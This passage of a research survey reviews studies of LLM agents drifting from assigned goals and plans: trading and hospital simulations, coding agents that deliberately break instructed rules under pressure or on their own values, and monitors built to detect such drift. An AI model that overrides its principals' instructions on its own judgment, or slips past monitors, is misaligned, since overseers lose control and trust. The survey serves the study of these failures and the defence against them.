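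Repeating the plan every five steps should help if a long history weakens the influence of the original instruction. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that it could already follow more of the plan than it did without reminders. The other three models complied about as much as before, yet they too solved more problems. The reminders may have helped them in some other way, for example by drawing them back from irrelevant parts of the code.

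Compliance was also only loosely related to success. Successful runs had significantly higher compliance scores for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard problems, which it also failed more often. On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, but that comparison covered only the 31 problems that at least one model had solved with the standard plan.

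The result for patching before reproduction is the hardest to interpret because the labelling rules, as described, count a new test written after the patch as validation. Unless the researchers adjusted the rules for this plan, an agent that followed it would appear to have skipped reproduction.

### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might follow its own plan more closely than a developer's. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three models on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified. They compared three conditions:

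- The agent works without a declared plan, reasoning and acting one step at a time. This common design is called ReAct.
- The agent chooses a type of plan and writes the plan out. The harness then puts the plan in the context of an ordinary ReAct agent, but does nothing to enforce it.
- The agent chooses a type of plan, and the harness runs a program that enforces that type.

There were four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan can be revised after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. With a search plan, the agent tries several complete plans and keeps the run that a judging model picks.

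The researchers compared agents' declared plans with their actions using rules that match each declared step to what the agent did. A run counts as preserving its plan only if every step that the rules can score has a match, in the declared order. Extra actions in between do not matter. The researchers did not apply this test to the enforced runs, where the harness determines the order.

In the unenforced condition, the agents preserved their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model and the dataset, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. They preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 preserved 36.7% of plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. Because a single missing step counts as failure, the rate would fall with length even if the chance of carrying out each step were constant. For DeepSeek-V4, a constant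 chance per step would imply a rate of about 23% for the longer plans, close to the observed 21.4%. Gemma-4-26B fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, far more than a constant chance per step would explain.

These percentages depend on judging whether a whole run kept to its plan, which is much harder than judging whether an action edits a file. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other on 71% of them (kappa = 0.35), and the rules agreed with them about as well (kappa = 0.31 and 0.34). The rules can also count a justified change of plan as a failure. In one published trace, an agent planned to put a pillow on a sofa and then look for a second one, but found both pillows on the same armchair. An agent that therefore skipped the search would have left its plan for a good reason.

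Oota and colleagues report that forcing DeepSeek-V4 to use whichever type of plan worked best on each dataset raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The gains were smaller when the harness enforced the type of plan the agent had chosen.

| DeepSeek-V4's success rate | No declared plan | Declared, unenforced | Own choice, enforced | Best single type, enforced |
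|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |

The enforcing programs also do more than make an agent follow its plan. The search program, for instance, gets several attempts at each task. Giving an ordinary ReAct agent three attempts, with the same judge choosing between them, closed only part of the search program's lead on ALFWorld and WebArena. The predefined type comes closest to pure enforcement, since it carries out a list of steps without revising it. With DeepSeek-V4, it succeeded on 55.6% of ALFWorld tasks, a modest gain over unenforced plans, and 37.2% of WebArena tasks, a clear loss. Keeping to a plan seems to help less than having a harness that breaks up the work well or allows several attempts.

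The agents' choices of plan type did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. A judging model's rating of a plan was also a weak predictor of whether the agent would succeed with it.

### Execution with the plan and knowledge supplied

When an agent fails to complete a plan, the plan may have been bad, the agent may have lacked some knowledge, or it may have made mistakes in carrying the plan out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which only the execution can go wrong. The model has a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At turn t it receives a word kₜ, looks up its number D(kₜ) and adds it to a running total:

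Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D(kₜ).

The words serve as the plan, and the list supplies the knowledge. If the numbers are 12 and −5, the correct running totals are 12 and 7. A model that answers 13 and then 8 has made one mistake, because it correctly subtracted 5 from its first answer. Accuracy at a given turn therefore reflects only the mistakes made at that turn.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have made a mistake in only about 14% of runs by then. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers, but they had trouble keeping the total up to date while looking numbers up.

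The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the history they gave the model. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and attribute it to the model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation of its context, since another wrong total fits the pattern after a series of wrong ones.

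Larger models completed more turns. When the history contained only correct answers, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100. But wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate, so greater size did not remove this self-conditioning.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors, at least in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned about a new one. Without reasoning, the models may have been unable to ignore the errors, so the failure is not purely a matter of disposition.

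This seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues' test, in which QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, continued a weaker model's loop. But QwQ-32B had to pick up from the flawed reasoning, while the Qwen3 models saw only wrong answers and started reasoning from scratch. An agent whose harness keeps all its old reasoning is closer to QwQ-32B's situation.

Asking the models to recheck their totals helped little. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner, and Qwen3 models made new mistakes while checking. Showing the models only their most recent turns worked better, but this method suits the task unusually well because the latest total is all a model needs from the past. An agent repairing software, by contrast, may need a file it read a hundred steps ago.

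To see whether real agents fail in the same way, Sinha and colleagues searched annotations of failed runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough upper estimates of self-conditioning, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it still holds the false belief that caused it.

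### Stating the right choice and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest mismatch between an agent's reasoning and a single action. The agent faces a row of buttons that give different average rewards, with some randomness, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has tried it. The agent then presses the button with the highest value.

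The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. Its reasoning identified the correct button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The greedy choice is the button with the highest value among those already tried. It differs from the correct button only when the correct one is new, so the model was pressing a button it had already tried after identifying a new one as correct.

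Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. A faulty harness is an unlikely explanation, because the harness pressed a random button when it could not find a valid action in the model's output, and a random press would seldom be the greedy choice. The model also seemed able to use information about the buttons. Gemma2 27B came close to UCB's results when the harness made it try every button once at the start.

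The researchers then trained two smaller Gemma2 models with rewards for good results. Both received more reward after training, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for untried buttons increased exploration further. Training can therefore change the tendency to stay with familiar choices, but the team measured the gap in the larger model, so these results are only indirect evidence that training closes it.

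### Whether written reasoning drives the action

All comparisons of a model's actions with its own words assume that the words describe what produces the actions. But a model may write a sensible plan because the prompt asks for one, and then choose its actions largely on other grounds. A mismatch would then mean that the plan was an inaccurate report of how the model chooses its actions. The agent would not have abandoned the plan, because it never relied on it, so making the agent more persistent would not address the problem.

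This objection does not affect Liu and colleagues' compliance scores, because a developer wrote the plan and the program identified the phases from the actions. It is a stronger objection to Oota and colleagues' work. Giving DeepSeek-V4 its own declared plan changed its success rate by no more than four percentage points on any dataset, as one would expect if the plan had little influence on its actions. However, the plan could also have influenced the actions without making them more successful.

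In the button task, the objection can be only partly right, because written reasoning must affect which buttons the models press. The Gemma2 models tried about a quarter of the ten buttons without it, and the two larger ones tried about 65% with it. The conclusion in the text may still not determine each press. A more direct test would be to change the button named in the reasoning and see whether the model's action changed too. If it did not, the 87% would be evidence that the model could do the calculation, but not that it was trying to act on the result.

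### Checking preconditions and backtracking

An agent can also fall out of step with its plan because the plan omitted something. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, built a harness that lets a ReAct agent repair its plan during the run. It keeps a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current subgoal at the top. Whenever a new subgoal becomes current, an action fails or the situation changes materially, the harness asks the model whether the subgoal still serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it now. It then does one of the following:

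- If the subgoal is complete, it removes it from the stack.
- If the subgoal does not serve the task, it returns to the goal below.
- If something is missing, it places the missing precondition on top as a new subgoal.
- Otherwise, it lets the agent act.

After two failures in a row on the same subgoal, the harness prompts the model to diagnose the problem. If a precondition is missing, it goes on the goal stack. If the fault is temporary, the agent tries again. If the task was divided badly or the subgoal is a dead end, the agent returns to the goal below it on the stack.

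In one test, an agent had to settle the cost of a shared dinner through a simulated payment app. Its search for a friend's contact details failed because it had not logged in. An ordinary ReAct agent alternated between the same forbidden requests and badly formatted logins until it ran out of steps. With the new harness, the model identified the missing login after the first error, logged in and made the payments. Its run passed all ten checks, while the ReAct agent's run passed one.

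On the harder tasks in AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps that this test came from, the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised its success rate from 8.6% to 30.7% with the harness. The same model answered the harness's questions, so it could often name what was missing when asked, even though it had not acted on that knowledge unprompted. The harness also gave it more model calls and a short memory of earlier attempts, which may account for some of the gain. GPT-4o improved only from 30.2% to 31.7%, about six more tasks out of 417.

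Using only part of the harness can be worse than using none of it. On the easier AppWorld tasks, GPT-4o solved 48.8% with plain ReAct and 50.0% with the full harness, but only 39.3% with the harness without the diagnosis. The checks also use many tokens. With them, Qwen3.5-9B used about twice as many tokens per run on the harder AppWorld tasks, though fewer per solved task. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it used more tokens even per solved task.

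Backtracking changes the list of goals but does not undo the agent's actions. If the agent has already paid the wrong person, returning to an earlier goal does not recover the money. The failed attempts also stay in the history that the model reads, where they could encourage further errors of the kind Sinha and colleagues found. The checks rely on the model's own judgement, and the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner and waited 81 turns for a reply would probably have reported that waiting served the task and that nothing was missing.

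## Simulations that measure goal drift

Goal drift is hard to measure in real work because one action may serve several goals at once. Researchers therefore build simulations in which each choice either serves the assigned goal or works against it.

### A trading fund with two incompatible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put an agent in charge of a stock portfolio at a fictional fund, Apex Capital. They use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other message, to give the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents three months. The agent receives a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it can look up emissions, buy, sell and answer emails. The fast-growing companies all emit carbon and the clean ones hardly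 grow, so no purchase serves both goals.

The simulation has four settings:

- Baseline: the agent starts with no stocks, and nobody tries to influence it.
- Pressure: for 30 steps, news articles and emails argue for the competing goal. For example, a pension fund complains that environmental investing is costing its retirees money.
- Goal switching: the agent has to pursue the competing goal for a while, then drop it.
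- Goal switching with pressure: the articles and emails begin when the agent should switch.

The messages never tell the agent to change its goal. About once in five steps, management announces that there is nothing to buy that quarter. This also shows the agent that management is present and could issue new instructions. If the agent starts to drift, articles praising the fund's new direction appear.

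In the goal-switching settings, the agent's real goal was low emissions, but it first had to maximise returns until the fund managed $5 billion. After that, it had to invest only for low emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. It had to check the fund's size itself. The researchers decided in advance when the fund would reach $5 billion, after 2 to 64 steps, and made sure that by then more than 95% of the portfolio was in stocks chosen for profit. They scored the next 10 steps. The settings reflect a concern that more advanced agents could come to treat something they pursue as a means, such as money, as an end in itself.

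Each variation ran with 20 random seeds, numbers that determine which stocks, articles and emails appear. In the goal-switching settings, all 20 runs of a model continued from one recording of its first phase, so they show less of the model's natural variation than 20 separate runs would.

### Two drift scores

Drift through action measures where the agent puts its available money. Let α(t) be the amount invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal, and θ(t) the amount available, including money from sales. The aligned share over the scored period is

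φ = Σ α(t) / Σ θ(t).

The score subtracts the share in the run under test from the share in a baseline run:

drift through action = max(0, φ_base − φ_test).

If the agent invests 80% of its money in aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Without the baseline correction, the score would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and half of that would reflect money the agent keeps out of aligned stocks even without pressure.

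Drift through inaction measures what the agent fails to sell. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that fit the temporary goal, then

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_base).

An agent that ends with 45% of its portfolio in such stocks, against 5% in the baseline run, would score 0.40.

Both scores range from 0 to 1. Because a run that does better than its baseline counts as 0, random differences between runs can only raise the average. Few runs beat their baseline, so this bias is probably small.

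Unspent money also counts as drift through action. In one published trace, an agent in its low-emission phase tried to split about $21 million equally among two solar companies and two oil companies. The oil stocks were not for sale that quarter, so only half the money went to aligned stocks, those of the solar companies, and the rest stayed unspent.

### Results for models from 2024

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. When the agents were under pressure and the system prompt only stated the goal, scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, such as the pension fund's complaint, caused more drift than blunt demands.

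A more explicit prompt almost eliminated this drift. It told the agent that it had only one goal and should spend its whole budget on that goal and ignore the other. With the plain prompt, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had drift scores above 0.9 on the profit goal, while the two weaker ones scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The stronger models improved proportionally more with the explicit prompt. They could evidently keep to the goal under the same pressure, so a lack of ability does not explain their high drift scores.

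However, every baseline run used the explicit prompt, even when the run under test used the plain one. An agent given the plain prompt, and so told only to maximise profits, might put some money into clean companies even without receiving any emails. That money would count as drift caused by pressure. Comparing plain-prompt runs with and without pressure would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the pressure.

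The explicit prompt was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals, and agents drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs.

Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. In the runs without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku put almost all its new money into the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones as the first phase grew longer. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the conference version of the study by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, reports an inaction score of 0.72 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the hardest condition, which had 64 steps of the temporary goal followed by pressure. The model bought clean stocks but kept most of its old high-emission ones, although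 the prompt told it to sell them. The paper describes the model's drift in this condition as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

### Why the agents drifted

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations by replacing parts of the history that the agent saw before it had to switch.

To test whether distance from the system prompt alone causes drift, the researchers replaced the whole first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The models mostly drifted much less than with the real history, and hardly more as the message grew, so distance alone is a poor explanation. But a model can easily ignore a repeated token, so the test does not rule out an effect of a long history full of relevant material.

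Another explanation is that agents imitate patterns in their context. After 32 quarters of buying for profit, another such purchase is the most likely continuation. To test this, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and actions with a meaningless sentence. An agent that imitated this history would produce more nonsense, fail to call its tools and receive the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted more in the original runs tended to be more susceptible in this test too.

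The statistical support for imitation is only suggestive. For each model and score, the researchers correlated the results of this test with the original ones across five phase lengths. The six correlations they could calculate ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, and most were not significant. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual threshold. Any two quantities that rise with phase length will also correlate, whatever causes them. An agent that copies nonsense is also no longer pursuing any goal, so its behaviour doesn't show that it would copy a goal.

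The third explanation is that some models are better at reminding themselves of the real goal. To test this, GPT-4o mini continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude continued from GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual, and Claude drifted through action for the first time. Most of these differences were not significant, and Claude still did much better than GPT-4o mini when both continued from the same history.

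The researchers also tested whether agents drifted because a larger portfolio is harder to rearrange. They emptied the history at the switch but left the portfolio as it was. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the first phase, so the history must have caused the rise. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, but it does not show whether the agents were copying their old actions or had been persuaded by their old reasoning.

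### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo et al. (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. They left out one kind of pressure, distracting requests from colleagues, because in early trials it often produced long loops of replies but little drift.

They also replaced the two scores with one that depends on what the agent holds at step t:

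drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total.

If an agent holds 70 of 100 units in aligned stocks and 30 in misaligned ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, where 0.4 is the difference between the two shares. If it then sells the 30 units and buys aligned stocks, its drift returns to 0, whereas a score summed over the whole run would still include the earlier mistake. The measure has no baseline correction, and it counts money in neither group as half misaligned.

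Under pressure alone, with profit as the goal, every newer model's drift stayed close to zero for 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model take over one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for 10 more steps, with GPT-4o-mini's messages in its context as if they were its own. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift.

The table summarises this test and three others. In the switching test, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and kept pursuing it for 10 more after it should have switched. Another model then took over. In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited the system prompt to give low emissions as the goal. In the conflicting-instructions test, a user message contradicted the system prompt at the start.

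| Model | Takes over a drifted run | Takes over after a missed switch | Goal reversal | Follows system prompt over user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Adopts new goal | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Some drift remains | Adopts new goal | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Partly recovers | Some drift remains | Adopts new goal | Seldom |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without | Continues drifting | Some drift remains | Adopts new goal | Seldom |
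| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Partly recovers | Some drift remains | Adopts new goal | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without | Some drift | Some drift remains | Keeps old goal | Seldom |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues drifting | Some drift remains | Keeps old goal | Third best, after the GPT models |

GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered in all of these stock-trading tests. All the inherited histories came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model from the same developer, and the first test used only one of its runs. The results therefore cannot show how often a model would inherit drift from agents in general. They still matter for systems in which one agent hands work to another, because passing a test from a clean start did not predict how a model would behave after taking over from an agent that had drifted.

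Models that firmly follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, do not always resist drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt fairly reliably but was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet changed goals without trouble after a reversal. The comparison covers too few models to measure how strongly following the hierarchy is linked to resisting drift.

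### The right goal and the wrong portfolio

After the missed switch, most of the newer models correctly stated that the goal was now profit. They invested each new budget in fast-growing companies but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. Qwen3-235B did the same in a run with no inherited history. It wrote that profit was the sole objective and called two slow-growing stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell, and invested only the new money.

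The system prompt had told Qwen3 to use its entire budget, including old investments that it could sell. Menon and colleagues describe models in this position as aware of the goal but seemingly incapable of pursuing it. The transcript suggests a narrower failure, because Qwen3 had a tool for selling and had named the right stocks to sell. It may have misread the instruction or failed to recall it. It may also have favoured leaving its investments as they were, much as Schmied and colleagues' model identified a new button as the best choice but pressed a familiar one.

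The combined score makes this failure look worse than a measure of new purchases alone would. Suppose an agent has 300 units in old stocks and receives 10 new units each quarter. If it invests every new unit correctly for 10 quarters but sells nothing, 300 of its 400 units are still misaligned and its drift is 0.75. Arike and colleagues' two scores describe the fault more exactly, because the agent's drift through action would be close to zero and its drift through inaction would be high.

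### An unclear prompt and a hospital queue

Menon and colleagues added the instruction about old investments because they suspected that the original prompt was unclear. That prompt told agents to spend the whole quarterly budget on the goal, and an agent could reasonably conclude that this did not include stocks it already owned. When GPT-5-mini took over a drifted run, it recovered only partly with the original prompt but fully with the added instruction. The other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did slightly worse.

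They also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, while staff warnings and news reports urged it to treat the sickest first. Patients in critical condition had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Drift was the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient came first. For example, suppose there are two insured and two uninsured patients. If the agent moves one critical uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones and leaves the other uninsured patient at the back, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order, so drift is 0.5.

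Most newer models followed the insurance rule under pressure, although their scores fluctuated more than in the stock simulation. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Models recovered better from GPT-4o-mini's history than they had in the stock simulation, and only Qwen3-235B and, in one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash still drifted notably. Recovery may have been easier because sorting a queue leaves fewer choices than managing a portfolio. Each condition had only five seeds.

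### Coding agents with conflicting values

The emergency room simulation raises the possibility that an agent departs from its instructions because it objects to them. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agents used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and completed 12 programming requests in random order. A file of standing instructions gave them a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule told the agent to write test-account passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. A separate experiment used the opposite rule, which forbade this.

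Half the experiments added pressure through comments in the code. Some comments were mild, such as a tip from another developer that most teams now skip a certain security check. Others were stronger, such as a notice that auditors had found a serious violation. Each experiment had ten runs per model.

| Rule favours, with comments urging the opposite | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
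|---|---|---|---|
| Data utility over privacy | Almost always broke the rule | Often broke it | Few clear violations |
| Privacy over data utility | Almost no violations | Almost no violations | Broke it deliberately in some cases |
| Convenience over security | Increasing violations | Increasing violations | Less consistent |
| Efficiency over security | Every run broke it by request 9 | Few violations | One run in ten broke it throughout |

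GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 readily abandoned rules that conflicted with privacy or security but seldom abandoned rules that protected them. Grok Code Fast 1, however, stopped protecting privacy when given comments that raw data would improve predictions. An agent that refuses to put passwords into code is overriding an explicit instruction, even if many users would welcome the refusal. Anyone able to add comments to the project could exploit this behaviour by inventing a security concern.

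Some violations may have been unintentional. The researchers checked the convenience rule by searching the code for the required passwords, so an agent that forgot to include them counted as breaking it. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule increasingly often even without pressure, but the model used as a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did not find that they had planned to. In the efficiency experiment, by contrast, the judge found no planned violations by GPT-5 mini at the first request but found them in every run by the ninth.

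That shift from following a rule to deliberately breaking it is the clearest example of drift in these experiments. But the strongest comments gave orders with immediate effect and threatened to report violations to a senior manager, whereas the emails in the trading simulation never gave orders. An agent might reasonably take such a comment for a newer company policy, in which case it should stop and ask.

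### The newest models in long coding runs

Newer agents seem to stay on their goal well in ordinary work. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and other models on building browser games. The runs last hours and take around a thousand model calls, and the harness shortens the history several times during a run. The study measures goal retention and plan adherence. Goal retention is whether the work still serves the task, including any changes approved during the run. Plan adherence is whether the work follows the plan the agent wrote at the start.

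GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both plan adherence and goal retention throughout. In the last quarter of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's goal retention stayed at 100% but its plan adherence fell to 91.4%, mostly because it was doing work approved after it had written the plan. The study calls this adaptation, but a measure based only on the original plan would have counted it as drift.

These results don't show how the same models would respond to hostile emails or to a history in which another agent had drifted, both of which caused trouble for earlier models. They also measure whether the work serves the goal, but an agent can pursue the right goal and still stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that had no competing goal and required a certain number of valid items, such as files that meet a condition. In some settings, agents with a standard harness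 completed none of the tasks, while agents with a harness that kept a list of the remaining work completed 25–50%.

### How to detect drift

In the trading and coding experiments, researchers can score actions automatically because they designed each choice to be right or wrong. Outside a simulation, someone has to judge whether an action serves the goal.

A simple way to measure drift is to ask the agent what goal it is generally following. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their runs and had a judging model sort the answers. Models that drifted more also tended to state a drifted goal more often, but not always. In the runs without pressure that had the longest first phases, Claude 3.5 Haiku had lower drift scores than GPT-4o but stated a drifted goal more often. In one run with pressure, Haiku accurately recited the instruction to switch to low emissions, then said it was now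 selecting stocks purely for financial returns.

Asking an agent about its goal can also change the behaviour being measured. When asked in one run, GPT-4o stated its goal, began to review its portfolio and recommended selling two high-emission stocks it had been keeping. *ContextEcho* (2026) avoids this problem by copying the context at several points in real coding sessions and questioning the model on each copy, so the original run continues undisturbed. The study tests for changes in the assistant's manner, not its goal, but the same method could test whether an agent can still state the goal it was given.

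Another method is to have a language model judge the agent's trace. Its performance depends considerably on the information it is given about the agent's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares four such monitors on completed runs, using the probability that a monitor scores a malicious run higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| What the monitor knows besides the run | Score |
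|---|---|
| No information about the agent's instructions | 84.3% |
| The agent's system prompt and description | 89.7% |
| The user's request, treated as the authorised goal | 90.9% |
| A structured profile of the agent's purpose, permissions and limits | 94.9% |

These monitors rate maliciousness, so the figures don't measure how well they would detect an agent that tidied code it hadn't been asked to change but had no malicious intent.

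A judge can also give different verdicts on the same trace. Saebo and colleagues found simple pattern matching more reliable than their judge, whose ability to recognise deliberate drift varied. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) avoids a judge for similar reasons. Its monitor turns the trace into a graph of actions and a sequence of phases, then applies fixed rules. These rules can detect an unusual pattern of work, but they might miss a well-organised rewrite of the wrong module.

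*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's role, goal and evidence over a whole run. The monitor is less effective when the agent only reads and reasons, because no change in the environment confirms that the agent has settled a question. It is then hard for any monitor to distinguish an agent that sensibly rechecks a figure from one that is avoiding a final answer.

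A harness can also compare each action with the original instruction during the run. *AgentTether* (2026) does this by measuring how similar they are in meaning. It is strictest about destructive actions and most lenient about gathering information, and it uses a language model to confirm high-risk cases. Similarity is a rough guide. If a developer asks an agent to "fix the rounding test", the action "rewrite the rounding function" is close in meaning but goes beyond the request.

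Checking one action at a time would probably miss Qwen3's failure to sell, because each purchase fitted the goal and the fault was an action it never took. Asking Qwen3 for its goal would also miss the failure, since it would have answered correctly. A record of its holdings would reveal the problem, as would a judge given both the holdings and the instruction to use old investments.

### When drift is the wrong name

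All these detectors need a standard for what counts as drift, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation an open problem. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) suggests asking whether the governing objective has changed. By that test, an agent that fixes a login bug and updates a related security library is still fixing the bug, but one that goes on to speed up unrelated database queries has drifted. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for a subgoal that has taken over, such as a search that continues after the agent has found what it needed.

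Several results in this section are not drift, if drift means that behaviour moves away from an assigned goal during a run. GPT-5-mini's incomplete recovery with the original prompt was at least partly a response to an unclear instruction. The models that obeyed a contradictory user message did so from the start, so they did not move away from a goal they had been following. Menon and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trying to be helpful, or may have recognised the test and tried to show flexibility.

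Agents that failed to switch goals hardly changed their behaviour when the goal changed. The same is true of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the goal reversal. The edited system prompt did not indicate that the goal had ever been different, while 15 steps of history showed the agent pursuing profit. "Failure to switch" describes this behaviour more accurately than "goal drift", and a developer might address it by announcing the change in a new message.

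A preference for the competing goal is harder to identify, because it can be present from the start but show only when the agent has an excuse to act on it. The test is to run the same prompt without pressure. GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule against anonymising data until comments argued for privacy, after which it broke the rule almost every time. In the opposite experiment, comments against privacy had almost no effect, so the violations came from the model's preference and the pressure together. It is reasonable to call this drift if the word doesn't imply that the agent lost track of its instructions.

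*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal is present but the model no longer connects it to what it refers to. A single drift score does not distinguish them. The harness can remove the goal when it shortens the history. For example, an agent may edit a forbidden file because a summary left out the prohibition, even though it is following every instruction left in its context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites work by Chen on summaries that silently erase safety constraints. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes a similar loss when one agent delegates work to another.

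## Repeated runs of the same task: random or consistent errors

A single trace can show that an agent failed, but not whether it would fail again. Suppose a developer gives an agent the billing job 30 times, with the same files and request. If the agent marks the test as skipped in all 30 runs, the developer can expect it to do so next time. If it skips the test in three runs and corrects the number in the other 27, it can evidently do the job, and whether it does so in a given run is largely a matter of chance.

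### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

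error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model and varied the run.

A question with two options shows how the measure behaves. Write a right answer as (1, 0) and a wrong one as (0, 1). The Brier error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from (1, 0), so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one 2. If the model is right in a share q of its runs, its average answer is (q, 1 − q), which gives

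bias² = 2(1 − q)²

variance = 2q(1 − q)

error = 2(1 − q).

| Share of runs that are right | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
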